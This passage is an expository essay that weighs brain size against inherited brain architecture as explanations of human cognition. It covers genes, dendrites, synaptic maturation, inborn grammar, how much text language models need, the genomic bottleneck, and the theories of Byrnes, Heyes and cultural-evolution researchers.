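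In *The evolution of distributed association networks in the human brain* (2013), the psychologists Buckner and Krienen linked the brain's size to its organisation. In the embryo, chemical signals from a few centres guide what young neurons become, and early activity from the senses helps to organise the areas that receive it. These influences keep sensory areas in a chain, where each area passes information to the next. As the cortex expands, more of it lies far from the signalling centres and between the sensory areas. Buckner and Krienen suggest that this territory becomes "untethered" and forms long-range connections with other untethered territory. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen*, the resulting networks might have made language and planning possible without having evolved for either.

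If they are right, a gene that only enlarged the cortex would also reorganise it, and much of the evidence for the architecture account would fit the size account equally well. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* reports that, of two networks involved in mental control, the one further from sensory systems is more enlarged in humans relative to macaques, which fits the hypothesis. But the difference was barely statistically significant, and it does not show that distance caused the expansion.

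Evidence from marmosets complicates the hypothesis. The default network is a set of human association areas that are active when people remember, plan or think about others. In *Macroscale cortical organization and a default-like apex transmodal network*, Buckner and Margulies (2019) examined marmoset brain connections using data from other researchers' injections of chemical tracers. They found a candidate for the same network in a brain 1/180th the size of a human's, although some of its links to the parietal lobe were weak. The basic layout may therefore be much older than the human line, in which case later brain growth enlarged a layout that already existed.

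Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by enlarging an animal's cortex and tracing how the extra tissue connects. The mice that grew a larger neocortex when given the human gene *ARHGAP11B* would be suitable.

### Cell types and gene activity

Humans do not seem to have gained any major class of brain cell. *From the brain cell atlas to precision neurology* (2026) reports that most basic types of neuron and supporting cell are highly conserved across mammals. *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution* (2023) matched 57 cell types in the middle temporal gyrus of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. About 24% of the genes it compared had substantially different activity patterns in humans. Only 139 genes, fewer than 1% of those compared, also worked with other genes in ways that were stable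 across other animals but different in humans.

Jorstad and colleagues found in 2023 that gene activity in neurons from the same part of the brain was more similar between chimpanzees and gorillas than between chimpanzees and humans, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Gene activity must therefore have changed faster in the human line. But brain size also changed faster in that line, while chimpanzee and gorilla brains stayed roughly similar in size. If a larger brain requires neurons to use their genes differently, brain growth could explain part of the faster change in gene activity.

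Researchers can study earlier stages in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Differences and similarities between human and chimpanzee neural progenitors* (2016) found that gene activity differed more between founder cells and the neurons they produce than between the two species. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* (2026) compared organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas and found human-specific gene regulation in basal radial glia, founder cells that add neurons to the growing cortex. Changes in these cells could increase the number of neurons, which would support the size account. None of these studies links a change in gene activity to a mental ability.

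### The electrical properties of human dendrites

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives signals. In 2018 Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues studied their electrical behaviour in living tissue from rats and from people who had surgery for epilepsy or brain tumours. Human dendrites were longer, and signals faded more on their way to the cell body. The branches of a human neuron may therefore work more independently, with each one combining its own inputs before the cell responds.

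Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that some human dendrites produce an electrical spike that is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and smaller when the input is stronger. If inputs A and B are each just strong enough to trigger a spike, either one alone produces a large spike but both together produce a small one, so the dendrite can signal "A or B, but not both". A simple model neuron that adds its inputs and fires above a threshold cannot do this, because if either input alone is enough to make it fire, both together are too. Such model neurons can do it only as a network.

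More computing power in each neuron would be an alternative to having more neurons. The recordings show that human dendrites can behave this way in a slice of tissue, but not whether people use the ability when they think. Without similar recordings from apes, we can't tell whether the ability is specific to humans.

A wider comparison in 2021, also by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues, covered ten mammals, from a shrew to humans. In nine of them, the density of the channels that carry current across the cell membrane followed a regular relationship with neuron size. Human neurons had fewer channels than that relationship predicts, so they seem to have changed in more than size. However, the only other primates were macaques and marmosets, so the change might have occurred in an ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. The human tissue also came from patients, and the study did not link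 the channels to any cognitive ability.

### Slow-maturing synapses

Human brains take a long time to mature. In 2011 Petanjek and colleagues examined the prefrontal cortex of 32 people who had died at ages from birth to 91. Most excitatory synapses form on dendritic spines, and children had two to three times as many of these spines as adults. The surplus kept shrinking through the third decade of life. This long period of change gives experience more time to determine which connections survive.

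How far humans differ from apes in the timing of synapse development depends on the measure. In 2012 Liu and colleagues found that the activity of synapse-related genes in the prefrontal cortex peaks at about age five in humans, but before age one in chimpanzees and macaques. A year later, Bianchi and colleagues counted synapses directly in young chimpanzees and found a peak between three and five years, much closer to the human pattern. Much of the slow development may therefore have evolved before the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

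Tissue from young apes is very rare. Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, noted that nobody had microscopic data on the prenatal cortex of great apes. Klavert, Radjabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, have since compared newborn chimpanzees with humans and macaques of matching age. They found a pattern of gene activity specific to human infants in immature cells of the type that produces myelin, which insulates nerve fibres. This suggests that insulation, as well as synapse formation, may follow a different course in humans.

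Slow development could be a by-product of brain growth. Pattaro, Ghibaudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* that larger-brained mammals have more neurons that remain immature long after birth. Luppi and colleagues propose that association cortex outgrew its oxygen supply, and that the shortage reduced myelin and kept synapses changeable for longer.

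But human neurons also mature slowly without a large brain around them. In 2021 Schörnig and colleagues grew neurons from the stem cells of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and the human ones developed more slowly. In 2019 Linaro and colleagues transplanted human neurons into the brains of newborn mice, where they took months to mature while the surrounding mouse neurons took weeks. Something inside the cells must therefore control at least part of the timing. The duplicated gene *SRGAP2C*, which delays synapse maturation, probably contributes.

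Some evidence also suggests that the timetable affects cognition. Mutations in the gene *SYNGAP1* can cause intellectual disability. In 2024 Vermaercke and colleagues found that human neurons with only one working copy of the gene matured unusually fast after transplantation into mice. The gene has other functions, so the faster development may not cause the disability. But of the cellular differences between humans and apes, slow maturing is the strongest candidate for an inherited change that growth alone does not explain. It does not specify what people will know, and it may even leave more for them to learn.

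### Inborn grammar

The strongest claim for genetically specified brain architecture is that humans inherit a mechanism for grammar. Its supporters argue that children learn rules for which they have heard too little evidence. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and asks, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A simpler rule would move the first "is", which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Both rules work for short sentences such as "The dog is hungry", and children rarely hear the longer questions that would show which rule is right. Yet when Crain and Nakayama tested children aged three to five in 1987, the children made other mistakes but not the one the simpler rule would produce.

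In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) narrowed the claim by separating everything that language requires, including memory, hearing and control of the voice, from whatever is unique to humans and to language. They suggested that the unique part might be only recursion, an operation that can apply to its own result. For example, "the cat" can become part of "the owner of the cat", which can become part of "the sister of the owner of the cat". They also thought recursion might have evolved for another purpose, such as navigation, counting or keeping track of social relationships.

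In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky reduced the mechanism to a single operation called Merge, which joins two elements into a set. Merging "read" and "books" gives {read, books}, and merging that set with "will" gives {will, {read, books}}. Since the output can always become an input, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of structures. They argue that a mind either has Merge or lacks it, so a single mutation might have produced it. They think Merge appeared after the origin of *Homo sapiens* and before people spread from Africa around 60,000 years ago.

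Merge's logical simplicity does not imply that it is biologically simple. Martins and Boeckx argued in 2019 that it could have evolved in steps. An early human might have been able to join two words but not to join the result to a third. Berwick and Chomsky also suggested that grammar may depend on a complete ring of fibres linking frontal and temporal areas, which other primates seemed to lack. The arcuate branch that Becker and colleagues found in chimpanzees makes it less likely that the ring appeared suddenly.

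A single large mutation is also improbable. Most useful mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. Mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread but much rarer. De Boer and colleagues weighed these two effects in 2020 and concluded that several mutations with moderate benefits were a more likely route to language than one with a huge benefit. The first person with Merge would also have had nobody to talk to. Berwick and Chomsky answer that Merge would have improved private thought first, which is possible but hard to test.

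Some linguists accept an inborn contribution but reject the focus on recursion. Pinker and Jackendoff pointed out in 2005 that words, sound patterns and subject-verb agreement are also peculiar to language, and that recursion explains none of them. They think natural selection adapted many parts of the mind for communication. Others doubt that all languages use recursion. Everett argued in 2005 that Pirahã, a language spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, does not put one clause inside another. Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues disputed his analysis. Even if Everett is right, people can have an ability that their language does not use, and a child of Pirahã parents could presumably learn Portuguese.

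Deaf children provide some of the best evidence that people are born with a tendency to create language. Goldin-Meadow and other researchers found that deaf children whose families do not sign invent gestures and combine them in a consistent order. In Nicaragua, deaf children who met at new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language, and younger children who joined later made it more systematic. So children add structure that was not in the gestures or signing they saw. But it took several groups of children to develop the full language, and the tendency to create structure might not be specific to grammar.

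### The history of *FOXP2*

The disorder linked to *FOXP2*, which for a time looked like a gene for grammar, extends beyond grammar. About half the members of a London family known as KE have severe difficulty with speech. In 1990 Gopnik reported that the affected members also had trouble with grammatical features such as tense and number. In 1995 Vargha-Khadem and colleagues found that they had difficulty coordinating movements of the mouth and face, and scored lower on average than their unaffected relatives on non-verbal tests. In 2001 Lai and colleagues traced the disorder to a change in one letter of *FOXP2*, which regulates many other genes.

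Later studies weakened the early evolutionary evidence that had seemed to fit a recent origin of language. In 2002 Enard and colleagues reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two places, and that the human version had spread within about the last 200,000 years. But in 2007 Krause and colleagues found both changes in Neanderthals. In 2018 Atkinson and colleagues analysed a larger and more diverse set of human genomes and found no sign of recent selection. The earlier result had come from a small sample with few people of African descent.

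Many other animals have *FOXP2*, and it affects learning in some. In 2007 Haesler and colleagues reduced its activity in young zebra finches, which then copied their tutors' songs inaccurately. In 2014 Schreiweis and colleagues found that mice with the human version of the gene turned a learned response into a habit more quickly. The gene seems to help animals learn sequences of movements, which speech requires, but it does not contain a rule of grammar.

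### Language models and the amount of text they need

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next word in a text, and they now write grammatical sentences without built-in rules of grammar. In 2023 Piantadosi, who also proposed the information-capacity theory with Cantlon, argued that these models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Many linguists had claimed that nobody could learn grammar from examples without inborn knowledge of it. The models show that a general learning method can learn grammar this way, given enough text.

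The usual reply is that language models need far too much text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 150,000 times as many. Children may be able to learn from so much less because they have a head start that the models lack.

Researchers have therefore trained models on less text. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants may use no more than 100 million words of training text. The best entries came close to human scores at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. However, many of them went through the same text dozens or even hundreds of times. Models trained this way also usually learn from written text, which contains more complex sentences than parents' speech to small children.

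In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues made a closer comparison by training models on transcripts of speech to children. The models learned to predict words well, but when they formed questions like the one about the barking dog, their answers fitted the simpler, incorrect rule better than the correct one. This supports the view that children have something that helps them learn this and that these models lack.

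In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors also objected that language models can learn languages that no human could. If so, the models' success would be little evidence of how people learn. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on altered English. Some alterations scrambled the word order, and others added rules that depended on counting words. The models learned normal English more easily. But in 2025 Ziv and colleagues tried more languages and more alterations, and in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

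Even if children need a head start, it need not be grammar. In 2011 Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had a computer program choose between grammars that treat a sentence as a string of words and grammars that group words into nested phrases. The program had no built-in preference for either type, and rated grammars by how simple they were and how well they explained the sentences. Given speech addressed to a single child, it selected a grammar with nested phrases. The program could represent nesting from the start, an ability people also use to plan actions and sort objects into categories, but it had to infer from the speech that language is nested.

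## How much of a mind the genome can specify

Any head start that children inherit, for grammar or for learning in general, has to come from the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each of the four possible letters takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, about 16,000 for every bit of the genome's capacity.

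A list of connections would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so the list would need 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) does the same calculation with rounder numbers. It leaves out the strength of each connection; including that would make the list longer.

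The genome has less than 775 megabytes of usable space for specifying a brain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated sequences make up 53 to 58% of the DNA in ape chromosomes other than X and Y. The genome also has to build the rest of the body. A longer genome doesn't go with greater intelligence, either. According to Zador, the human genome is about average in length for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long.

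A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, more than enough for such a table, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

### Short rules that wire large networks

The arithmetic rules out an inherited list of connections in humans, but not an inherited design. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" works for a grid of a thousand neurons or a trillion. Growing nerve fibres also follow chemical markers on other cells, so a rule can specify which types of cell connect without identifying each neuron.

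In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) express the rules by which genes determine neural connections as *W* = *XOX*ᵀ. The table *X* records how active each gene is in each neuron, *O* records how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and *W* contains the resulting connection strengths. With 1,000 neurons and ten genes, *X* has 10,000 entries and *O* has 100, so 10,100 numbers determine the million connection strengths in *W*.

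The rule can be shorter still if each gene is most active at one place and less active farther away. Three numbers then describe each gene, two for its position and one for how far its activity spreads. Thirty numbers for the ten genes replace *X*, which brings the total to 130. The total stays the same even if the network grows to a million neurons, so a mutation that enlarges the brain could leave such rules unchanged.

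However, 130 numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible networks. Short rules can specify regular structures, such as a map of the visual field, but not a vocabulary of 20,000 arbitrary words. It is harder to tell whether they could specify an inborn grammar. Merge takes one sentence to state, but nobody knows how many wiring instructions a brain would need to carry it out.

### Zador's genomic bottleneck

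The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a mismatch Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. Yet some animals have complex skills with little time to learn them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Much of the wiring for such behaviour must therefore be inherited, he argues, so evolution must have found compact rules for producing it.

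Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity may even help. A short set of rules cannot record every detail that helped one ancestor in one place, so evolution would tend to keep rules that work in many situations. He notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring, as one would expect if evolution had reused a general circuit.

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. This supports the idea that animals in general inherit their brain architecture, but it does little to explain why humans differ from chimpanzees. He calls humans an outlier because they spend so long learning, and he sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack.

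### Compressing artificial networks

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a small "genome" could produce a working artificial network (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). A large network performed a task, and a much smaller network served as the genome, taking the labels of two neurons and calculating how strongly they should connect. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to imitate its connections, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle.

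The table shows how well the generated networks performed before they had any training of their own. Guessing would score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Connections and other settings in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary network after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
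| Sorting photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In a video game, networks compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost as well as trained ones. The best evidence that compression favours general solutions came from a simulated running animal. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble or slide along on its back, while networks compressed only 4.9-fold through the bottleneck made it run normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

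The other results on learning were less favourable. Networks generated for the photographs started with higher scores but improved no faster than random ones. Those generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from nothing. Shuvaev and colleagues had more success transferring networks from photographs to house numbers. Generating only the first two layers, which detect simple visual features, gave faster learning than copying those layers, but generating the last two slowed learning. A compact genome can therefore give a network a good start without making it better at learning.

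The method also differs from evolution in that what each large network learned went back into its "genome", as if parents could pass on their education through DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their compression ratios are far below the 600,000 that a complete description of the human brain would require, although they calculate that larger networks should allow higher ratios.

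High compression may reflect the task more than the genome. Barabási and colleagues trained gene-like rules directly and got more than 80% of digits right with about 4,000-fold compression. But a method that used a random matrix instead of biological rules did about as well on the same network. Digit recognition evidently needs far fewer parameters than the full network contains.

Wiring rules save the most information when a network repeats the same part many times. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of one module and tested them on whether a run of recent digits contained an odd or even number of ones. For runs of up to 40 digits, with 80 neurons per module, training every link between neighbouring modules required setting about 243,000 connections. A small generator could produce those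 links instead, and it needed to be only slightly larger for longer runs. When the modules were small, the generated networks also performed better than the directly trained ones after random damage to their connections. These results support Zador's suggestion that repeated circuits reduce the information needed to specify inherited wiring.

Two other approaches are closer to biology. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reports that when Stöckl, Lang and Maass evolved only the probabilities that one cell type connects to another, the resulting networks could control movement without learning. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. That figure is less certain, because the random sample included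 only 65 competent networks and its connection strengths were drawn differently.

### One per cent or fifteen

If humans differ from chimpanzees in brain design, the instructions for that difference must be among the genetic differences between the species. The geneticist Katie Pollard explains in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* that the commonly cited difference of about 1% covers only DNA with a counterpart in both species, where about one letter in 100 differs.

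Yoo and colleagues compared nearly complete genomes, including repetitive regions that earlier studies had left out. They found that 12.5 to 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in another species. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, so they fall near the lower end of this range. Adding the single-letter differences gives the figure of about 15% that has circulated since. (The same study dates the split between the two lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, somewhat later than the seven million years often quoted.)

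Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a stretch of 1,000 letters has ten changed letters and a block of 130 that the other species lacks. Counting letters gives 140 differences, or 14%. But a single mutation can add or remove the whole block, so counting mutations might give only 11, or 1.1%. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) explains that researchers usually count each gap as one difference, and that repeated DNA also varies a good deal within a species.

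Neither percentage measures how much the brain's design has changed. Most differences have little or no effect, but changing a single letter can alter what a gene does. Proteins have changed little, and *Apparent differences between human and chimp proteomes are reduced* reports that 29% of proteins with a direct counterpart in the other species are identical. Many of the important changes may therefore affect when and where genes are active.

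There are about 35 million single-letter differences between the two species, and about half arose in the human line. By a rough calculation, recording the position and new letter of each human change takes about 10.5 bits, or 23 megabytes in total. If only 1% of these changes mattered, recording them would still take a few hundred kilobytes, about as much as the text of a novel. That is far too little to list the brain's connections but enough for many new wiring rules, so the amount of genetic change can't settle the dispute between the size and architecture accounts.

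### What the human-specific genes do

Experiments on particular genes are more informative. *ARHGAP11B*, which increased the number of neurons in ferrets, began as a partial copy of an older gene. In 2016 Florio and colleagues showed that its effect on precursor cells depends on a later change to a single letter of its DNA, which gave the protein a new ending. In 2020 Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, and the fetuses developed a larger cortex with more precursor cells, more neurons in its upper layers, and folds, which marmosets normally lack.

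Organoid experiments link the gene more directly to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In 2022 Fischer and colleagues found that adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, the precursors that contribute most to cortical expansion. Blocking its effect in human organoids reduced their number to the chimpanzee level. The gene mainly affects cell number, as expected under the size account.

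The *NOTCH2NL* genes change the number of cells by delaying when precursor cells turn into neurons, which leaves time for extra rounds of division. In 2018 Fiddes and colleagues removed the genes from human organoids, and precursor cells turned into neurons sooner. Adding a *NOTCH2NL* gene to mouse organoids delayed this step.

*SRGAP2C* adds spines to neurons and delays their maturation. In 2021 Schmidt and colleagues found that mouse neurons with the gene also receive more connections, both from nearby cells and from other parts of the cortex. The mice were better at learning to tell textures apart with their whiskers. In 2024 Libé-Philippot and colleagues reduced the activity of *SRGAP2C* and a related gene in human neurons transplanted into mice, and the synapses matured much faster. *SRGAP2C* is the clearest case of a human gene that changes brain architecture and improves learning,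 but the skill it improves is one that mice already have.

Human accelerated regions lie mostly outside genes and hardly changed in other mammals. Many seem to be enhancers, which control when and where a gene is active. One of them, HARE5, regulates a gene that influences precursor cells. In 2015 Boyd and colleagues gave mouse embryos either the human or the chimpanzee version. The human version made precursors divide faster and produced brains about 12% larger. In 2025 Liu and colleagues replaced the mouse's own version with the human one and found a smaller increase that lasted into adulthood. Different parts of the cortex also acted more independently. HARE5 affects cell number first, but the larger brain also seems to work somewhat differently.

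Rapid genetic change does not by itself indicate better brains. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, searched for the most changed regions of each ape genome, whether or not those regions were conserved in other mammals. A region qualified if it had about 29 changes in 500 letters, compared with about three in an average stretch. They found 1,596 such regions in humans and 2,517 in chimpanzees. High mutation rates explain part of the change, though Luo and colleagues also see signs of natural selection. Some of the human regions act as enhancers in the developing brain, and some in heart cells.

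A correlation between genes and brain size can mislead too. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (Keeney, Dumas and Sikela, 2014) proposed that a short protein segment called DUF1220 drove brain growth. Humans have about 272 copies, chimpanzees 125 and macaques 35, and the number of copies correlates closely with the number of cortical neurons. Because elephants have only one copy, Keeney and colleagues predicted that elephants would have fewer neurons than humans. A count published the same year confirmed this for the cortex but not for the whole brain. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that extra copies cause brain growth.

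Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that the genetic evidence favours circuits for general learning and motivation, and that no genetic evidence supports circuits dedicated to language or to understanding other minds. The genes above fit this view, since they add cells, slow development or increase connections in ways that could help with almost any task. But researchers have studied only a few genes in detail, usually in mice, where an experiment would be unlikely to reveal a gene for grammar.

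### Cortex that takes its function from its input

Experiments on ferrets suggest that genes don't entirely fix what each part of the cortex does, because a part can still process input it doesn't normally receive. In the 1980s Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the brain's relay for sound, which then passed visual signals to auditory cortex. By 2000 they had found that cells there responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and formed a similar but less orderly map.

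The ferrets could also use the rewired cortex to see. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, only the normal hemisphere received the light. When the researchers later showed the light to the rewired hemisphere alone, the ferrets still went to the spout for light, so their auditory cortex was working as a visual area, though a less precise one.

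Blind people provide similar evidence. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age, and the subjects made more mistakes reading braille. In 2011 Bedny and colleagues found that in people born blind, this cortex responds more to sentences than to lists of unrelated words. Tissue that usually handles vision can therefore take part in understanding language, which is hard to explain if language depends on a special kind of cortex.

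Evolution cannot have prepared the brain specifically for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old. Yet literate people develop an area on the underside of the left temporal lobe that responds strongly to written words, and it appears in nearly the same place whatever script they read. In a 2016 study, Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The brain connections at five predicted where the reading area would appear. Existing wiring therefore helps determine where the area develops, even though its function comes from learning to read.

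In 2023 Makin and Krakauer argued that researchers have overstated how far cortex can change its function. They think many apparent changes strengthen abilities and connections that were already present but hard to detect. Visual cortex in sighted people does receive some input from other senses, so their account may well explain part of the evidence from blind people. It is less convincing for the ferrets, because surgery gave their auditory cortex a new source of input.

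### Organisation before experience

Other experiments show how much brain structure arises without experience. In 2000 Verhage and colleagues studied mice whose neurons could not release the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Their brains still formed normal layers and fibre pathways before birth, although the neurons later died. In 2001 Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove added a second source of FGF8, a growth signal, at the back of the cortex in mouse embryos, and some of the mice developed part of a second map of the whiskers. Chemical signals in the embryo therefore help determine where the brain's areas form.

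Some abilities also appear at the first opportunity. Zador notes that when rat pups first leave the nest, they already have cells that become active at particular places. The pups have to learn each new place, but they inherit the tendency to make maps. Human newborns look longer at face-like patterns than at scrambled ones.

Evidence on whether monkeys are born with a preference for faces is mixed. Zador cites an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them at first sight. But in 2017 Arcaro and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex and tended to look at hands instead of faces. Seeing faces seems to be necessary for these areas to develop, whether or not monkeys inherit a preference for them. An inborn preference could still guide development by ensuring that a young animal sees many faces.

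### Byrnes's division of the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds a general theory on this idea in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning its signals are at first no more useful than those of an untrained artificial network. The steering part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, has inborn circuits for hunger, pain, fear and social drives, which determine what counts as a reward.

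On this theory, a newborn looks at faces because a simple detector in the brainstem turns its eyes towards them. The cortex then receives many images of faces and learns to tell people apart. The genome has to specify only a crude detector and a good learning rule, not a description of a face as adults understand it. This would explain both why newborns prefer faces and why Arcaro's monkeys lacked face areas.

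Children born with almost no cortex provide some support for this view. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described such children smiling, laughing and showing preferences for familiar people, so some emotional reactions do not need a cortex. His observations show that the steering part can do a good deal, but they do not show that the cortex starts without useful knowledge.

Byrnes accepts that genes set the learning part's large-scale connections, its learning rules and how these vary from area to area. Under the definitions used here, these are all part of brain architecture, but the drives are not. His theory could therefore fit the architecture account if humans have a better learning rule than chimpanzees, or the size account if they only have more cortex.

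One objection is that the theory is hard to refute. If an ability appears at birth, a supporter can credit it to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. Researchers could test the theory better by looking for an ability that depends on the cortex, concerns a particular subject such as faces or tools, and works the first time without relevant experience. Rat pups' maps of space come close to meeting these conditions, but a general learning system might form such maps very quickly.

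The theory also has to explain how simple inborn circuits can produce complex human motives. A brainstem detector can respond to a smile, but wanting the respect of one's colleagues requires learned ideas about colleagues and respect. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict inborn reactions from its own thoughts, so that a thought can later trigger the reaction even when no one is smiling. He regards how this works in detail for human social drives as an open problem. Until someone identifies the circuits, the claim that the genome supplies these motives remains mostly a hypothesis.

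### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks humans inherit less specialised social abilities. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people learn from one another how to imitate, infer others' thoughts and feelings, and use language. In her view, culture supplies both knowledge and some of the mental processes people use to acquire it, while genes provide a friendlier temperament, more attention to faces and voices, and stronger general learning and memory.

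A child can see someone else's raised eyebrows but not its own, so to imitate the expression it needs a way to link the sight with the movement. Heyes proposes that children learn this link from mirrors and from adults who copy their expressions. In 2007 Catmur, Walsh and Heyes showed that training can change such links. People practised moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and afterwards the sight of a moving index finger activated the little finger's muscle more strongly.

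If newborns could imitate, they could not have learned to do so in the way Heyes proposes, but the evidence that they can is too doubtful to refute her account. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that very young babies copy adults who stick out their tongues. In 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies at four ages up to nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of the gestures. A 2021 meta-analysis did find an effect, but its size depended heavily on which researchers had done the studies.

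She compares mind-reading to reading print, since both seem to require instruction. In 2009 Pyers and Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early form of the new sign language, which had few signs for thoughts and beliefs. These adults did poorly on tests of false belief. Two years later they had learned more of these signs, and their scores had improved. Cantlon and Piantadosi likewise note that theory of mind depends on experience and develops gradually, at rates that vary widely among children.

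They also report that twin studies do not show the genetic effects we would expect if mind-reading were an inborn faculty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because twin studies measure the causes of differences between people. Genes build legs, but they explain very little of the variation in how many legs people have, because almost everyone has two. An inborn faculty that everyone shared would not show up in a twin study either.

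Evidence from apes is harder for Heyes to explain. In 2016 Krupenye and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person held a false belief about where something was hidden. The apes tended to look where the person would mistakenly search. Nobody had taught them to talk about beliefs, so at least a simple ability to anticipate others' actions may not need culture. Heyes has argued that simpler habits of attention and memory can produce such results, and an eye movement shows much less understanding than an explanation of what someone believes would.

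Byrnes and Heyes can agree that the human cortex contains no inborn theory of other minds, but they differ over what a child needs to acquire one. Byrnes's theory implies that a strong learning system and an interest in people could be enough, even if nobody explained anything. Heyes thinks the child also needs a community that already knows how to talk about minds. The Nicaraguan signers' improvement supports Heyes's account of explicit reasoning about false beliefs, although learning language late may have held them back in other ways too. But children in the same community developed much of their language without adults who already knew it, so Heyes's account is less convincing for language than for mind-reading.

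## Culture as the source of the human advantage

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average person probably plans ahead and reasons about causes better than the average chimpanzee, but argue that this does not explain how humans came to live in almost every habitat on land. Nobody could work out in one lifetime everything people need to know to survive in even one of those habitats. In their account, humans manage because they copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up. The theory mainly explains accumulated achievement, which it attributes to the ability to learn from others.

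In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the accumulation of culture to a ratchet. Faithful copying preserves each improvement to a technique, so the next one can build on it. He argued that chimpanzees learn what a tool can do but seldom copy exactly how another animal used it, so they often lose improvements. He later attributed human copying to an inherited readiness to share attention and goals.

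Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker give individual reasoning a larger role. They argue that people invent traps and medicines by reasoning about cause and effect, and that culture lets others learn these inventions with little effort. The two theories differ over whether people who use a technique generally understand why it works.

### How copying can improve a technique

Boyd and colleagues use an evolutionary model to explain why copying does not help a population if its only advantage is that it takes less effort than inventing. While copiers are rare, they get the same useful knowledge as inventors with less effort, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and the world may have changed since anyone last checked the information. Copying keeps spreading until the harm from outdated knowledge cancels the benefit of less effort. The population is then no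 better off than one in which nobody copies.

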